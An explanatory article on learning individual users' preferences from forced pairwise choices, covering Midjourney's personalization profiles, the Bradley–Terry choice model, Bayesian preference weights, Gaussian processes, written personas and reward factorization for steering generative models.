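# Learning a user's preferences from forced choices and using them to steer a model's outputs

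## What a forced choice tells a system about a user

Generative models are programs that produce text or images on request. Two people who type the same request often want different results, and they may not be able to put the difference into words. A system can learn about this difference by showing a user two outputs and asking which is better. This is a forced choice, in which the user has to pick one of two (or a few) options, usually with no way to abstain. After a series of these choices, the system can estimate what the user prefers and change its later outputs to suit.

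The default is what a model does when it has no information about the user. A stored preference is one the system keeps from earlier interactions, as numbers or text, and applies to later requests. Steering means using a user's stored preference to change the model's outputs for that user.

### Midjourney's ranking of image pairs

The image generator Midjourney has offered personalization of this kind since June 2024. A user types a prompt, such as "a cat in a field of poppies", and the model returns four images. At launch, according to Dataconomy's *Midjourney model personalization guide* (2024), the user opened a ranking page and picked one image from each pair shown. The feature unlocked after 200 picks, and anyone who tried it sooner got a warning. Midjourney's *Personalization for Niji*, which announced the same feature for an anime model, put the time for 200 ratings at about five minutes.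 That leaves about a second and a half per pair, which is only long enough to form a first impression.

Each click shows only which of two images the user picked. Midjourney's launch version also counted images the user had "liked" elsewhere on the site, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*.

A prompt leaves most of a picture open. The prompt about the cat, for example, doesn't specify lighting, medium or framing. The Decoder reports that before personalization, Midjourney filled these gaps from a default that reflected the combined preferences and biases of its community. With personalization on, the model is more likely to fill them according to the user's own profile. Users of version 6 turned the profile on by adding "--p" to the prompt. Midjourney's *Personalization*, the help page for that version, also describes a strength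 control that runs from 0 to 1000 and defaults to 100. Each profile has a short code, which anyone can use to generate images with that person's taste. Midjourney told Niji users that the profile changes every element of an image.

Midjourney has changed the number of picks it asks for. At the end of 2024, it lowered the threshold to 40 ratings, according to its announcement *Profiles and Moodboards*. The company expected a profile to be fairly stable by 200 ratings and better still at 2,000, and it saw no practical need for 10,000. The announcement gives no measurements to support these estimates. When version 7 came out in April 2025, users without a profile again had to rate around 200 images, according to the TechCrunch report relayed in Slashdot's *Midjourney Releases V7, Its First New AI Image Model*. Version 7 was the first Midjourney model to apply the profile by default.

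Some informal evidence suggests that picks reflect something personal about the user. Nijijourney's *Introducing Personalization!* (2024), a post by the team behind the anime model, describes an early event at which ten people were each meant to give about 10,000 ratings. Three of the resulting styles were identical. The organiser then admitted that two people had not turned up and that he had filled in the quiz three times himself. In another trial, the team mixed images from different people's profiles, and participants reliably chose the ones from their own profiles as their favourites. Both results are weak evidence, because the team was judging its own product and the post doesn't say how many people or images the second trial involved.

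Midjourney no longer builds profiles from pairs. Early in 2026, Midjourney's *Personalization and Web Updates* introduced an interface in which users scroll through a list of images and click the ones they like. The company expected it to be faster and more accurate, and to spare users the anxiety of choosing between two images. A click is still a comparison, but a looser one, because the user may have liked an unclicked image less than its neighbours or may not have noticed it. Midjourney's *Using the Website*, in a copy from August 2026, lists a user's main version 7 profile as compatible with the newer version 8.2.

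Midjourney still uses pairs of images, but to tune new models rather than to build user profiles. Its *Complete Tasks*, in a copy from June 2026, separates the grid task, which builds the user's own profile, from a rating task that appears before a new version comes out. In the rating task, the user picks one of two images, and Midjourney uses the answers to fine-tune and calibrate the new model. This is pooled tuning, which means training one model on the choices of many users without telling the users apart. In *V8.1 Updates*, Midjourney likewise thanked users for ratings that were helping to improve version 8.2.

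The two uses were once harder to tell apart. Midjourney's *Halting free-gpu rewards* explains that the ranking page where users earned their profiles has also supplied the site's front page and the company's shared algorithms. The post announced that Midjourney was suspending free computing time for raters because of automated abuse, which it put at perhaps as much as half. A pick that a script makes to earn free hours is no evidence of anyone's taste, but it looks like any other pick in the record.

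Chat assistants offer the same kind of choice when they show two replies side by side and invite the user to pick one. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026), developers conventionally use such comparisons to train a reward model, a function that scores an output by how much people are expected to prefer it, and then use the scores to guide the assistant's training. One reward model serves everybody, so a pick changes the shared default very slightly and isn't recorded under the user's name. A company could also store the pick for the user who made it. The button looks the same either way, so users can find out which happens only from the company's own account of its data. A personal profile doesn't have to come from picks. ChatGPT's, for example, draws on what the user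 has written.

### The logistic choice model

To get from picks to preferences, a system needs some assumption about how the two connect. The usual one is the logistic choice model, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every output a score, and the chance that the user picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

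Suppose that, for one user, image A has a score of 2 and image B has a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the user picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The chance never reaches 100%, so the lower-scoring image always has some chance of being picked.

That allowance goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In "A Law of Comparative Judgment" (1927), he supposed that each thing a person compares makes an impression whose strength varies from moment to moment around an average, following a bell curve. The person picks the thing that makes the stronger impression at the time, so they can answer the same question differently on two occasions even if their tastes haven't changed.

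The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the simpler form in 1952. They gave each option a positive strength and set its chance of winning at its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. This is the formula above if each strength is e raised to the option's score. In the example, the strengths are 7.39 and 2.72, so the higher-scoring option's chance of winning is 7.39 divided by 10.11, which is again 0.73.

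R. Duncan Luce extended the rule to any number of options in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). An option's chance of being picked is its strength divided by the sum of the strengths of all the options. Luce derived this from the axiom that the ratio between the chances of picking A and B stays the same whatever other options are available.

Luce's choice axiom is convenient when a user picks one image from a grid, but it fails when some of the images are near-copies. Suppose a user likes a cat picture and a landscape equally, and a second cat picture almost identical to the first is added. Under the axiom, the user would pick each of the three images a third of the time. A real user would more likely keep choosing the landscape half the time and split the other half between the cats.

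Reward models use the same formula. In the version Lee and colleagues describe, a neural network takes a request and a reply as input and outputs the score. Training then adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

### What a pick leaves out

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every image's score doesn't change its predictions. The scores therefore have no zero point separating images the user likes from images the user dislikes. The model predicts a 73% chance that the user will pick the higher-scoring image whether the user loves both images, with scores of 8 and 7, or hates both, with scores of −7 and −8.

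A system cannot tell from a pick that both options were bad. Nijijourney's instructions show that this matters in practice. The team told raters to skip any pair in which they liked neither picture, and advised them that 200 ratings of pictures they really liked were more useful than 1,000 of pictures they did not. Midjourney has wanted nearly the opposite for pooled tuning. Its *V8 Rating Party!* warned users that the images would be plain, boring and sometimes bad on purpose, to help the system learn. A choice between two dull images still shows which one the user prefers, and it misleads a system only if the system assumes the user wants to see more of the winner.

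A skip button helps, but a skip can mean more than one thing. Midjourney's page on tasks offers the button to users who like neither image. Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party*, on the final round of ratings before version 8, tells users to press it when they are not sure which image is better. A user may therefore skip a pair because both images are ugly or because both are beautiful. To distinguish these cases, an interface would need separate answers for "both are bad" and "I can't decide".

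A pick also doesn't show why the user made it. Say a user prefers a watercolour of a woman to a photograph of a man. The reason may have been the medium, the subject, or a badly drawn hand in the corner. The pick is equally consistent with all of these, and a system that guesses wrong will carry the wrong feature into later images. Nijijourney warned that a user who rated only pictures of women would end up with a profile that draws men badly. It therefore asked people to judge whether each picture could be the best of its category, even when they did not care for the category. The team also noticed that certain profiles produced unusually handsome men, and that women had made all of those profiles. It attributed this to people paying closer attention to subjects they care about. The observation comes from a handful of profiles and has other possible explanations, but it suggests that raters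 who are supposed to be choosing a style are also choosing subject matter.

A single pick does not show how strongly a user prefers one option to the other. A user who leans slightly towards A and a user who cannot stand B would both be recorded as picking A over B. A score difference of 1 in favour of A makes that pick 73% likely, a difference of 3 makes it 95% likely, and a larger difference makes it likelier still, so one pick cannot put an upper limit on the difference.

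Repeating a choice helps distinguish strong preferences from weak ones, because a user with a strong preference departs from their usual answer less often. If the system could show the same pair 100 times and the user picked A 73 times, the estimated difference between the options would be about 1. If the user picked A 95 times, it would be about 3. But careless clicking also produces departures, so a hasty user with a strong preference can give the same results as a careful user with a weak one.

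Few users would answer the same question 100 times, and those who did would remember their earlier answers, so varying the pairs is more practical. If a user picks a muted picture over a vivid one of equal quality, her choice shows which she prefers but not how strongly. If she still picks the muted picture when the vivid one is sharper and better composed, colour matters more to her than those differences in sharpness and composition. The model also connects pairs that share an image. When A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, it predicts that the user will pick A over C 88% of the time, even though the system never showed her that pair. The prediction is reliable only to the extent that a single score per image can represent her taste.

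### Two users of opposite taste

Tuning a model on pooled picks from different users loses even more information, which Lee and colleagues illustrate with two users. User A prefers a formal reply to a casual one, while User B prefers the casual one. A reward model shared by both users gives each reply only one score, so there is only one difference, d, between the formal reply's score and the casual reply's.

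The training penalty for each pick is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If d is 0, each pick has a probability of one half and a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 1.39. If d is 1, User A's pick has a probability of 0.73 and a penalty of 0.31, while User B's has a probability of 0.27 and a penalty of 1.31, which raises the total to 1.63. The total is the same if d is −1, so training pulls d back to 0. The model ends up scoring the two replies equally, although neither user is indifferent between them.

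The pooled record cannot distinguish these two people from two others who have no preference and click at random, since both pairs produce an even split. More pooled data would not help, because telling the pairs apart requires knowing who made each pick, and pooling discards that information.

If the split is uneven, with 70% of users wanting the formal reply, the penalty is lowest when the formula gives 70%, at a score difference of about 0.85. The shared model then scores the formal reply higher for everyone, so an assistant that always gives the higher-scoring reply will give three in ten users the reply they would have rejected. Pooling doesn't cause this problem where people agree. Almost nobody wants a picture of a hand with six fingers, for example, and a model can learn that faster from many users' picks than from one user's. The reason to keep a separate estimate for each user is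 to handle the matters on which people differ.

### The order of the work

Building such an estimate and using it involves several steps, and a mistake in an early one carries through to the rest.

1. Ask. The designer decides which outputs to pair, how to present them, and whether users may skip.
2. Estimate. The system turns the picks into preference weights, which are numbers saying how much the user values each feature of an output, or into a written description.
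3. Allow for noise and change. People misclick and contradict themselves, and some of them come to like different things.
4. Steer. The estimate has to alter what the model produces without spoiling the parts of the output that the user never complained about.
5. Test. Users compare steered outputs with the default on requests that played no part in the estimate.
6. Decide when to apply it. A user who always picks watercolours may still want a plain line drawing when she asks for a wiring diagram.

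## Turning one user's choices into weights or a written description

A system can store what it learns from a user's picks as numbers or as text. The numbers are preference weights for features such as length or formality. The text is a short description of the user, which a language model writes after reading the picks. A system can also skip the summary and paste the pairs themselves into the prompt. In each case, the system has to use a few dozen picks, and often fewer, to make predictions about outputs the user has never seen.

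### Fitting preference weights

The logistic choice model gives every output a score, but the score of one particular reply doesn't help to predict a choice between two new ones. The usual remedy is to build scores out of features. A list of numbers describes each output, and the output's score is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the user's weight for that feature. The chance of a pick then depends on the difference between the two lists:

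P(A over B) = logistic(w · d), where d = features of A − features of B

Here logistic(t) means 1 / (1 + e^−t), and w · d is the sum of the differences, each multiplied by its weight. A feature on which the two outputs match has a difference of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum. An ordinary logistic regression, with the differences as inputs and no constant term, finds the weights that best fit the record.

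Take a user who compares 12 pairs of replies. The replies in each pair differ only in length, and she picks the shorter one 9 times. If the feature is 1 for the shorter reply and 0 for the longer one, the difference is always 1 and there is a single weight, w, to find. The likelihood is the probability of her picks for a given value of w:

L(w) = logistic(w)^9 × (1 − logistic(w))^3

The likelihood is highest when logistic(w) equals 9/12, which gives w = ln 3, or 1.10. The standard error depends on how sharply the likelihood peaks. Each pick adds p(1 − p) = 0.75 × 0.25 to that sharpness, so 12 picks add 2.25, and the standard error is 1/√2.25 = 0.67. The 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 2.41, which includes zero, so the picks don't rule out that the user has no preference about length. In about 7% of such tests, someone choosing at random would pick the shorter reply at least 9 times.

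An estimate based on 12 picks is likely to be too extreme. This can be corrected with a prior, which specifies which weights are plausible before the user has picked anything. The prior is usually a Gaussian, a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ. If τ is 1, the prior implies that about 95% of users have a weight between −2 and 2, so they would pick the shorter reply between 12% and 88% of the time.

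Adding the prior turns the fit into a penalised one. The system looks for the weights that minimise

J(w) = −Σ ln logistic(w · d_i) + |w|² / (2τ²)

where d_i is the features of the chosen output minus those of the rejected one in pair i. The first term is large when the weights predict the picks badly, and the second is large when the weights are far from zero. For the user with 12 picks and a τ of 1, J is smallest where 9 − 12 × logistic(w) = w, at a weight of about 0.78.

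The posterior is the range of weights that remain plausible after the picks, with their probabilities. It has no simple formula here, so in practice people use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a bell curve that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak:

w ≈ Normal(ŵ, H⁻¹), where H = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) d_i d_iᵀ + I/τ²

In this formula, ŵ minimizes J, p_i is the fitted probability of pick i, and I is the identity matrix. With one feature, H is a single number, 12 × 0.685 × 0.315 + 1 = 3.59, and the standard deviation is 1/√3.59 = 0.53. The system can now estimate a probability of about 93% that this user prefers shorter replies. It predicts that she will pick the shorter reply 69% of the time, compared with 75% in her past picks.

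The same calculation for other records shows how the prior's influence fades:

| Shorter reply picked | Weight without a prior (standard error) | Weight with a standard normal prior (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| No picks yet | none | 0 (1.00) |
| 9 of 12 | 1.10 (0.67) | 0.78 (0.53) |
| 36 of 48 | 1.10 (0.33) | 0.99 (0.31) |
| 12 of 12 | no finite value | 1.76 (0.63) |

An unpenalised fit fails on the last row. When a user always picks the shorter reply, a bigger weight always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit. Such streaks are common in short records, so a system that fits one user at a time needs a prior or something equivalent. The estimate then depends on the prior, and halving τ to 0.5 would cut the weight for 9 of 12 from 0.78 to 0.43. The prior's effect also depends on the features' units. A weight per word is much smaller than a weight per hundred words, so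 designers usually rescale features to a common range before giving them all the same prior.

### Where the features come from

The feature in the length example can be measured by counting. Designers can write rules to compute other features, such as the number of headings in a reply or the brightness of an image. These rules take little compute and are easy to check, but nobody has one that measures whether an explanation is patronising.

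A language model can score qualities like that. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) used one model to come up with the features and another to score replies on them. They gave GPT-4o a prompt containing a fixed questionnaire of up to about a hundred questions, each with several possible replies, and asked it to list the qualities on which the replies differed. The prompt didn't include anyone's answers. GPT-4o produced 20 features and described both ends of the scale for each. Humour, for instance, ran from completely serious to highly playful. A smaller model then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on every feature. If that model put 40% probability on a 3 and 60% on a 4, the reply got 3.6, so the score reflected the model's uncertainty.

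Only the last step uses the individual's answers. It fits 20 weights by the logistic method, extended to more than two options by Luce's rule. The problem is convex, so the fitting procedure can't get stuck in a false minimum. Thonet and colleagues report that the full method did best overall against the alternatives they tried, with about 50 or 64 training answers per user. However, the users were simulated. GPT-4o answered on their behalf, wrote the replies and proposed the features. In one of the two datasets, the eight users were every combination of three traits: expert or childlike, brief or detailed, friendly or impersonal. A short list of named features should do well at recovering tastes built from a short list of named traits, but real users' tastes may be harder to reduce to such a list.

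The third source is a model's own internal numbers, often called an embedding. *SparseRM* (2025) runs a request and reply through a language model and takes its internal state at the last token. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, then re-expresses this state as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The method keeps the features that differ most between preferred and rejected replies and feeds them to a small network that produces the score. Nobody has to think of the features in advance. However, according to *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), the autoencoder learns its features separately from any preference task, so they may not be ones people care about. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) instead learns the features from many people's choices and keeps only a short list of weights for each person, so it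 depends on having other users to learn from.

### When features move together

More features can describe a user's taste better, but they also bring back the problem of not knowing why she made a pick. Suppose that in all 12 pairs the shorter reply was also the one without headings, and the user picked it 9 times. Her picks then depend only on the sum of the weights for brevity and for the absence of headings, so fitting cannot separate the two.

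With a standard normal prior on each weight, the system estimates both weights at about 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.76. Their sum is fairly well determined, at 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.58, but the user's picks give no information about their difference. The system's predictions are fine as long as short replies keep arriving without headings. When the choice is between a short reply with headings and a long one without, the two weights cancel and the system predicts 50%, even though the user may have a strong preference.

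The posterior records this uncertainty in the off-diagonal entries of H⁻¹, which show that if one weight is higher than estimated, the other is probably lower. A system that stores only the two weights loses this information. It would then report two mild preferences when the user may have a strong preference about one feature and none about the other. More picks of the same kind would not help distinguish these cases, but a few pairs in which the longer response does not also have more headings would.

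The calculation assigns weight only to the features on the list. If the system tracked headings but not length, it would attribute the user's choices entirely to headings, and the posterior would not show that length might also explain them.

### Tastes that don't follow a straight line

A single weight for length implies that if shorter is better, the shortest possible reply is best, but few people always want one-word answers. A user whose ideal is about 150 words will pick 150 words over 600, which counts in favour of brevity, and 150 over 20, which counts against it. The fitted weight ends up near zero, which wrongly suggests that she doesn't care about length.

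A designer who saw this coming could add a feature for distance from 150 words. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, offered a way to avoid having to guess. They dropped the weights and gave every output x a hidden value f(x). A Gaussian process supplies the prior. Under it, all the values together follow a joint bell curve centred on zero, and outputs with similar features have similar values. In their simplest version, the covariance between two outputs, which here is also their correlation, is

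K(x, x′) = exp(−(κ/2) × the squared distance between their features)

If length is the only feature, measured in hundreds of words, and κ is 1, replies of 150 and 250 words have a correlation of 0.61, while replies of 150 and 450 words have a correlation of 0.01. A pick involving a 150-word reply therefore gives the system some information about 250-word replies and almost none about 450-word ones. The curve of values can rise and then fall, as it must to match this user's taste.

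Chu and Ghahramani used Thurstone's bell-curve noise in place of the logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape. The chance that the user prefers v to u is Φ((f(v) − f(u)) / (√2 σ)), where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to that point and σ is the amount of noise in her judgements. The fit minimises

S(f) = −Σ ln Φ(z_k) + ½ fᵀC⁻¹f

Here z_k is the quantity inside Φ for pick k, and C is the table of covariances between all the outputs. This has the same form as J. One term penalizes poor predictions of the picks, and the other penalizes values that are unlikely under the prior, such as a sharp jump between two similar replies. A linear score with a Gaussian prior on its weights is a special case of a Gaussian process, with covariance equal to τ² times the dot product of the two outputs' feature lists. This problem is convex too, and Chu and Ghahramani also approximated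 the posterior by Laplace's method.

Their formula for a new pair, r and s, allows for what the system doesn't know:

P(r over s) = Φ((μ_r − μ_s) / σ*), where σ*² = 2σ² + the variance of f(r) − f(s)

Suppose the estimated values differ by 1 and the noise term 2σ² is also 1. If the system were certain of the values, it would predict that the user picks r 84% of the time. If the variance of the difference were 3, σ* would double and the prediction would drop to 69%. For outputs unlike anything the user has judged, the prediction moves back towards 50%, whereas a linear model would continue to extrapolate linearly.

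The approach takes more computation and needs more picks. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct outputs, which is manageable for one user with a few hundred picks. The need for more picks is the bigger difficulty, because learning the user's taste in each kind of output requires picks that cover that kind. Chu and Ghahramani also showed how to give each feature its own κ, so that irrelevant features have little influence, but with 20 features that means estimating 20 extra quantities from the same small set of picks.

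The 2005 model is still in use. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) builds on its likelihood and Laplace approximation, and *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) applies the same approach to choices between whole language models, to find the one a user likes best. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives as its first reason for using Gaussian processes that scores need not be linear. Both the linear and the Gaussian-process versions assume that each output has one value for the user, an assumption that *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* disputes.

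### Writing a description from the picks

The other way to store a preference is as a written description. A language model reads the user's picks and writes a paragraph about what this person seems to like, which then goes into the prompt of a model that judges or writes replies. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for this. It is meant to deal with the small number of picks per user and with what the paper calls preference attribution, which is working out why the user picked what they did.

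Their method divides a user's past pairs into a larger training group and a smaller validation group, and then takes three steps.

1. A language model sees a request and two replies from the training group. It guesses what kind of person the user might be, reasons about which reply they would like, and predicts the pick. The method discards the reasoning when the prediction is wrong. It repeats this ten times on random selections of pairs, and keeps the set of reasoning that best helps the model predict the validation picks.
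2. The model reads the surviving reasoning together with the picks, and writes the persona, a short description of the user.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the method runs another ten trials to find which past pairs are the most useful examples.

The finished prompt contains the persona and the selected pairs. Ryan and colleagues also tuned the instructions for writing a persona on one group of users, and found that the tuned instructions worked for other users and with other models.

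The researchers tested it on real people's choices from two sources. Chatbot Arena is a site where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models, and PRISM is a study in which people from many countries talked to chatbots about values and controversial subjects. Most of this data was not useful for studying individual taste, so the researchers dropped users with fewer than five pairs, requests with a single right answer, and pairs on which five language models all agreed. Of 13,383 Chatbot Arena users, 131 remained, with a median of seven pairs each. PRISM contributed 723 users, with a median of 22 pairs. They used the last 30% of each user's conversations for testing.

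The median Chatbot Arena user has seven pairs, so holding out 20% for validation leaves one or two. A judge guessing at random has a 94% chance of getting both of two pairs right in at least one of ten trials. For such users, getting the validation pairs right is weak evidence that the reasoning is correct.

The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the main experiment. They show how often each method predicted the user's pick. Guessing would score 50%.

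| What the predictor had | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Language model, running list of facts about the user | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| Language model, persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Language model, selected past pairs only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Language model, persona and pairs | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuned reward model, nothing about the user | 71.5% | 63.5% |
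| Fine-tuned reward model, persona | 72.2% | 64.0% |

The full method beats the plain language model by about five points on Chatbot Arena, although the margins of error are about plus or minus four points. On PRISM the gain is smaller but more certain, and the full method also beats a judge given the user's demographic details, which scored 53.9%. With this model, the written persona did not measurably improve accuracy. The past pairs alone did as well as the full method or better, and the persona alone did slightly worse than no information about the user. The persona helped a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, more. By itself, it raised that model's accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7% to 57.4%.

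The two bottom rows show results for a reward model that Ryan and colleagues trained on thousands of other choices from the same sources, without telling users apart. It predicted individual picks far better than any of the personalized prompts, and adding personas to it made no reliable difference. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the prompts, because the researchers had removed the pairs on which language models agreed, which may be the easiest pairs for language models to judge. Even so, when a system has plenty of pooled data, much of its accuracy will probably come from preferences that users share.

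On Chatbot Arena, results improved by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional pair of responses the user had chosen between, from 2 to 15 pairs, and five pairs were enough to beat the unpersonalised judge. Results on PRISM didn't show the same improvement. Ryan and colleagues attribute this to PRISM users having only five or six conversations each, so extra pairs often covered the same topic.

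The researchers could also check the personas' accuracy with PRISM, because its users had written a sentence or two at the start about what they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini compared these statements with the personas written by the 70B model and found a strong match 56% of the time. When the researchers substituted a random other user's statement, it found a strong match 46 to 47% of the time. The personas contain something specific to the person, but most of the matches could have come from descriptions that fit almost anybody. The researchers' grouping of the Chatbot Arena personas supports this, since the biggest groups were people who like analytical depth, structured information and learning new things.

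A single persona also has to serve every situation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *P-GenRM* that a user may want short replies while driving and more expressive ones in a casual chat. For each request, their model writes a new persona and a list of weighted criteria, then scores the replies against them. It repeats this several times and averages the scores to reduce the effect of any one misreading of the user. Repeating the scoring and including scores from similar users raised the model's accuracy by about 3%.

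### Putting past pairs in the prompt

The simplest way to use a record of a user's choices is to paste it into the prompt, with the chosen and rejected replies in each pair labelled. The model then has to infer the preference when it scores something new. This looks promising because the selected pairs accounted for most of the benefit with the largest model in SynthesizeMe.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether models that read such pairs learn the preference or something else. They took reward models trained to use four past pairs per user and found cases where the model correctly predicted the user's next pick. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some of the past pairs without changing the replies, and kept only the swaps that made the opposite prediction correct. A model that had learned the preference should have changed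 its prediction, but on average the models did so in only 14% of cases.

The models did use the pairs. In one dataset, adding them raised accuracy on the training examples from 48% to 97%, but the same model scored 53% on new examples, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned shortcuts from the content of the prompts and replies, such as which questions a user had asked before. Telling the model to pay attention to the labels didn't fix the problem. The share of changed answers rose from 7% to 9% in one dataset and fell from 21% to 8% in another.

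Their remedy is a form of test-time training, in which a model adjusts some of its own parameters while it is in use. They call it P-TTT, and it works on one of the weight matrices inside certain layers of the reward model. For each past pair, it takes the internal activations at the last token of the chosen reply, k⁺, and of the rejected reply, k⁻. It then updates the matrix W:

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

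The step size is η, and v is a direction derived from the part of the model that turns internal states into scores. When the model later scores a new reply with activation k, the update shifts the score by an amount proportional to the sum of (k⁺ − k⁻) · k over past pairs, where k⁺ and k⁻ are the activations for the chosen and rejected replies. A reply's score rises if it resembles the replies the user chose more than the ones they rejected.

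This reintroduces the labels as logistic regression does, through the difference between the chosen and rejected options. Fitting a logistic model by small steps also moves the weights along that difference, but the steps shrink as the model gets better at predicting the choice. P-TTT takes a full step for every pair and makes only one pass, so it is about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the pairs in the prompt, but it does not produce a posterior.

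Swapping all the labels reverses the sign of the update. Wang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model with one layer, the swap also exactly reverses the update's effect on the gap between two replies' scores. In their experiments, the predictions changed 78% of the time after a swap. A rate below 100% is expected because the reversed shift has to be big enough to overcome the shared model's original leaning, and because the researchers often swapped only some of the labels. Accuracy also improved. With the smaller of their two models, it rose from 53% to 75% on the dataset with two types of user, from 60% to 64% on the one with four, and from 51% to 61% on the one with the most varied users.

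All of these users were simulated. The first dataset had two types, one that always preferred the more helpful reply and one that always preferred the more honest reply. The models were also tiny by current standards, with about half a billion and one billion parameters. A much larger model may handle the labels better. Llama 3.3 70B's gains from past pairs suggest that it gets something useful from them, though the same shortcuts could produce part of those gains. Anyone who relies on pairs in a prompt can easily test their own model by swapping the labels.

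### Choosing between weights and text

A written description has an advantage over weights when the user has made very few picks, because a language model already associates some tastes with others. For example, it may infer from a preference for short replies that the user also dislikes long preambles, and apply that from the start. Logistic regression with independent priors makes no such connections, so it needs separate evidence for each weight. Even with pairs built to isolate length, a user who picks the shorter reply three times in four needs about 20 picks before the 95% interval for that weight excludes zero. The language model's assumptions work like a prior, but nobody chose them, and they may be stereotypes. Weights make better use of a long record, because a short description has to leave most of it out.

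Users can read and correct a written description more easily than weights. Someone who sees "prefers brief answers without examples" can delete the last two words. Weights on named features are almost as easy to edit, since an interface could show 20 sliders and let the user drag humour down to zero. Users can't interpret weights on a model's internal features or the matrix that P-TTT adjusts. But a readable description gives users control only if it affects the outputs. If the prompt also contains past pairs, those pairs may be shaping the outputs instead, as they were for Llama 3.3 70B. A user could then correct the description and see hardly any change.

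Weights come with an estimate of their uncertainty. For the user who picked the shorter reply 9 times in 12, the record would hold a weight of 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.53, and a later step could use the standard deviation to apply the preference cautiously. A description such as "prefers concise replies" would read the same after 9 picks of 12 as after 90 of 120, and it leaves out the three picks that went the other way. A designer can preserve some of this information by including the count in the text ("chose the shorter reply in 9 of 12 pairs"), although a model reading it may not weigh the numbers correctly.

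A written description is also more likely than weights to be convincing but wrong. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked language models to describe a user who would prefer the chosen reply in a pair, and then a user who would prefer the rejected one. In one pair, somebody asks whether brownies would be all right for a school cake drive. The model described the person who prefers a plain yes as valuing simplicity, and the person who prefers the reply about packaging as practical. GPT-4o judged whether each description matched the reply it was written for. Descriptions from the best open model, Llama 405B, did so 91% of the time, and its accuracy was only about six points lower for rejected replies than for chosen ones.

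Balepur and colleagues wanted these descriptions as training material, so it helps that a model can describe reasonable people who would prefer either reply. But it also means that a model can nearly always give a plausible reason for a real user's choice, whichever reply they picked and even if they misclicked. A persona's plausibility is therefore no evidence that it is right.

Weights can mislead too, since they can attribute the user's choices only to the listed features. But their mistakes are easier to trace, because the list is fixed in advance and the posterior shows when the choices don't separate the effects of two features. A written description can give any reason, including one based on facts about the user that the model made up. Both can be tested by predicting choices not used in the estimate, preferably between pairs of replies for which the rival explanations predict different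 choices. For example, if the user's real objection was to headings, a persona that mentions only brevity will wrongly predict that they prefer a short reply full of headings to a longer one without any.

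## Learning from other users when one user has made few choices

A system that describes each reply with 300 features has to estimate 300 weights for every user. Each pick gives information about only one combination of those weights, which depends on how the two replies differ. After 12 picks, the estimates for at least 288 combinations still come entirely from the prior, and the rest are still uncertain. If each vector of feature differences has length 1 and each weight has a standard normal prior, a pick adds at most 0.25 to the precision of the estimate (one divided by its variance). At best, 12 picks reduce the standard deviation on 12 combinations from 1 to 0.89. With only two weights to estimate, the same number of picks could reduce both standard deviations to 0.63.

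People who build recommender systems call it the cold-start problem when a new user has little or no record. The usual remedy is to study many other users first and find a small number of dimensions along which they differ. The system then only has to estimate where the new user falls on those dimensions.

### Base functions and a user vector

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call their version PReF. It gives reply y to request x the following score for user u:

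r_u(x, y) = λ_1 φ_1(x, y) + λ_2 φ_2(x, y) + … + λ_J φ_J(x, y)

The φs are base reward functions shared by all users. A neural network reads the request and the reply and outputs the values of all J functions. The λs form the user vector, a short list of learned numbers that represents one user. The difference between two replies' scores goes into the logistic choice model as usual.

Suppose there are two base functions, which roughly measure conciseness and formality, and reply A scores 2 points higher than reply B on the first and 2 points lower on the second. For a user with the vector (0.8, 0.3), the difference in score is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so the model predicts that they pick A 73% of the time. For a user with the vector (0.2, 0.9), the difference is −1.4, so the model predicts that they pick A 20% of the time.

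This is the same sum of weighted features as before, but the features now come from other people's picks. PReF arranges those picks in a table with a row for each training user and a column for each pair of replies. It must find the user vectors and the base functions together, and the result depends heavily on where the search starts. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore begin with a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table. They then adjust the user vectors and base functions to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, with a penalty on large user vectors.

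The data do not determine what each base function means, because doubling every base function and halving every user vector leaves every prediction unchanged, as does rotating the directions. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to name the directions from the replies at either end, its labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", were close to traits they had built into their data.

For a new user, the base functions stay fixed, so the penalised logistic regression used for a single user only has to fit J numbers.

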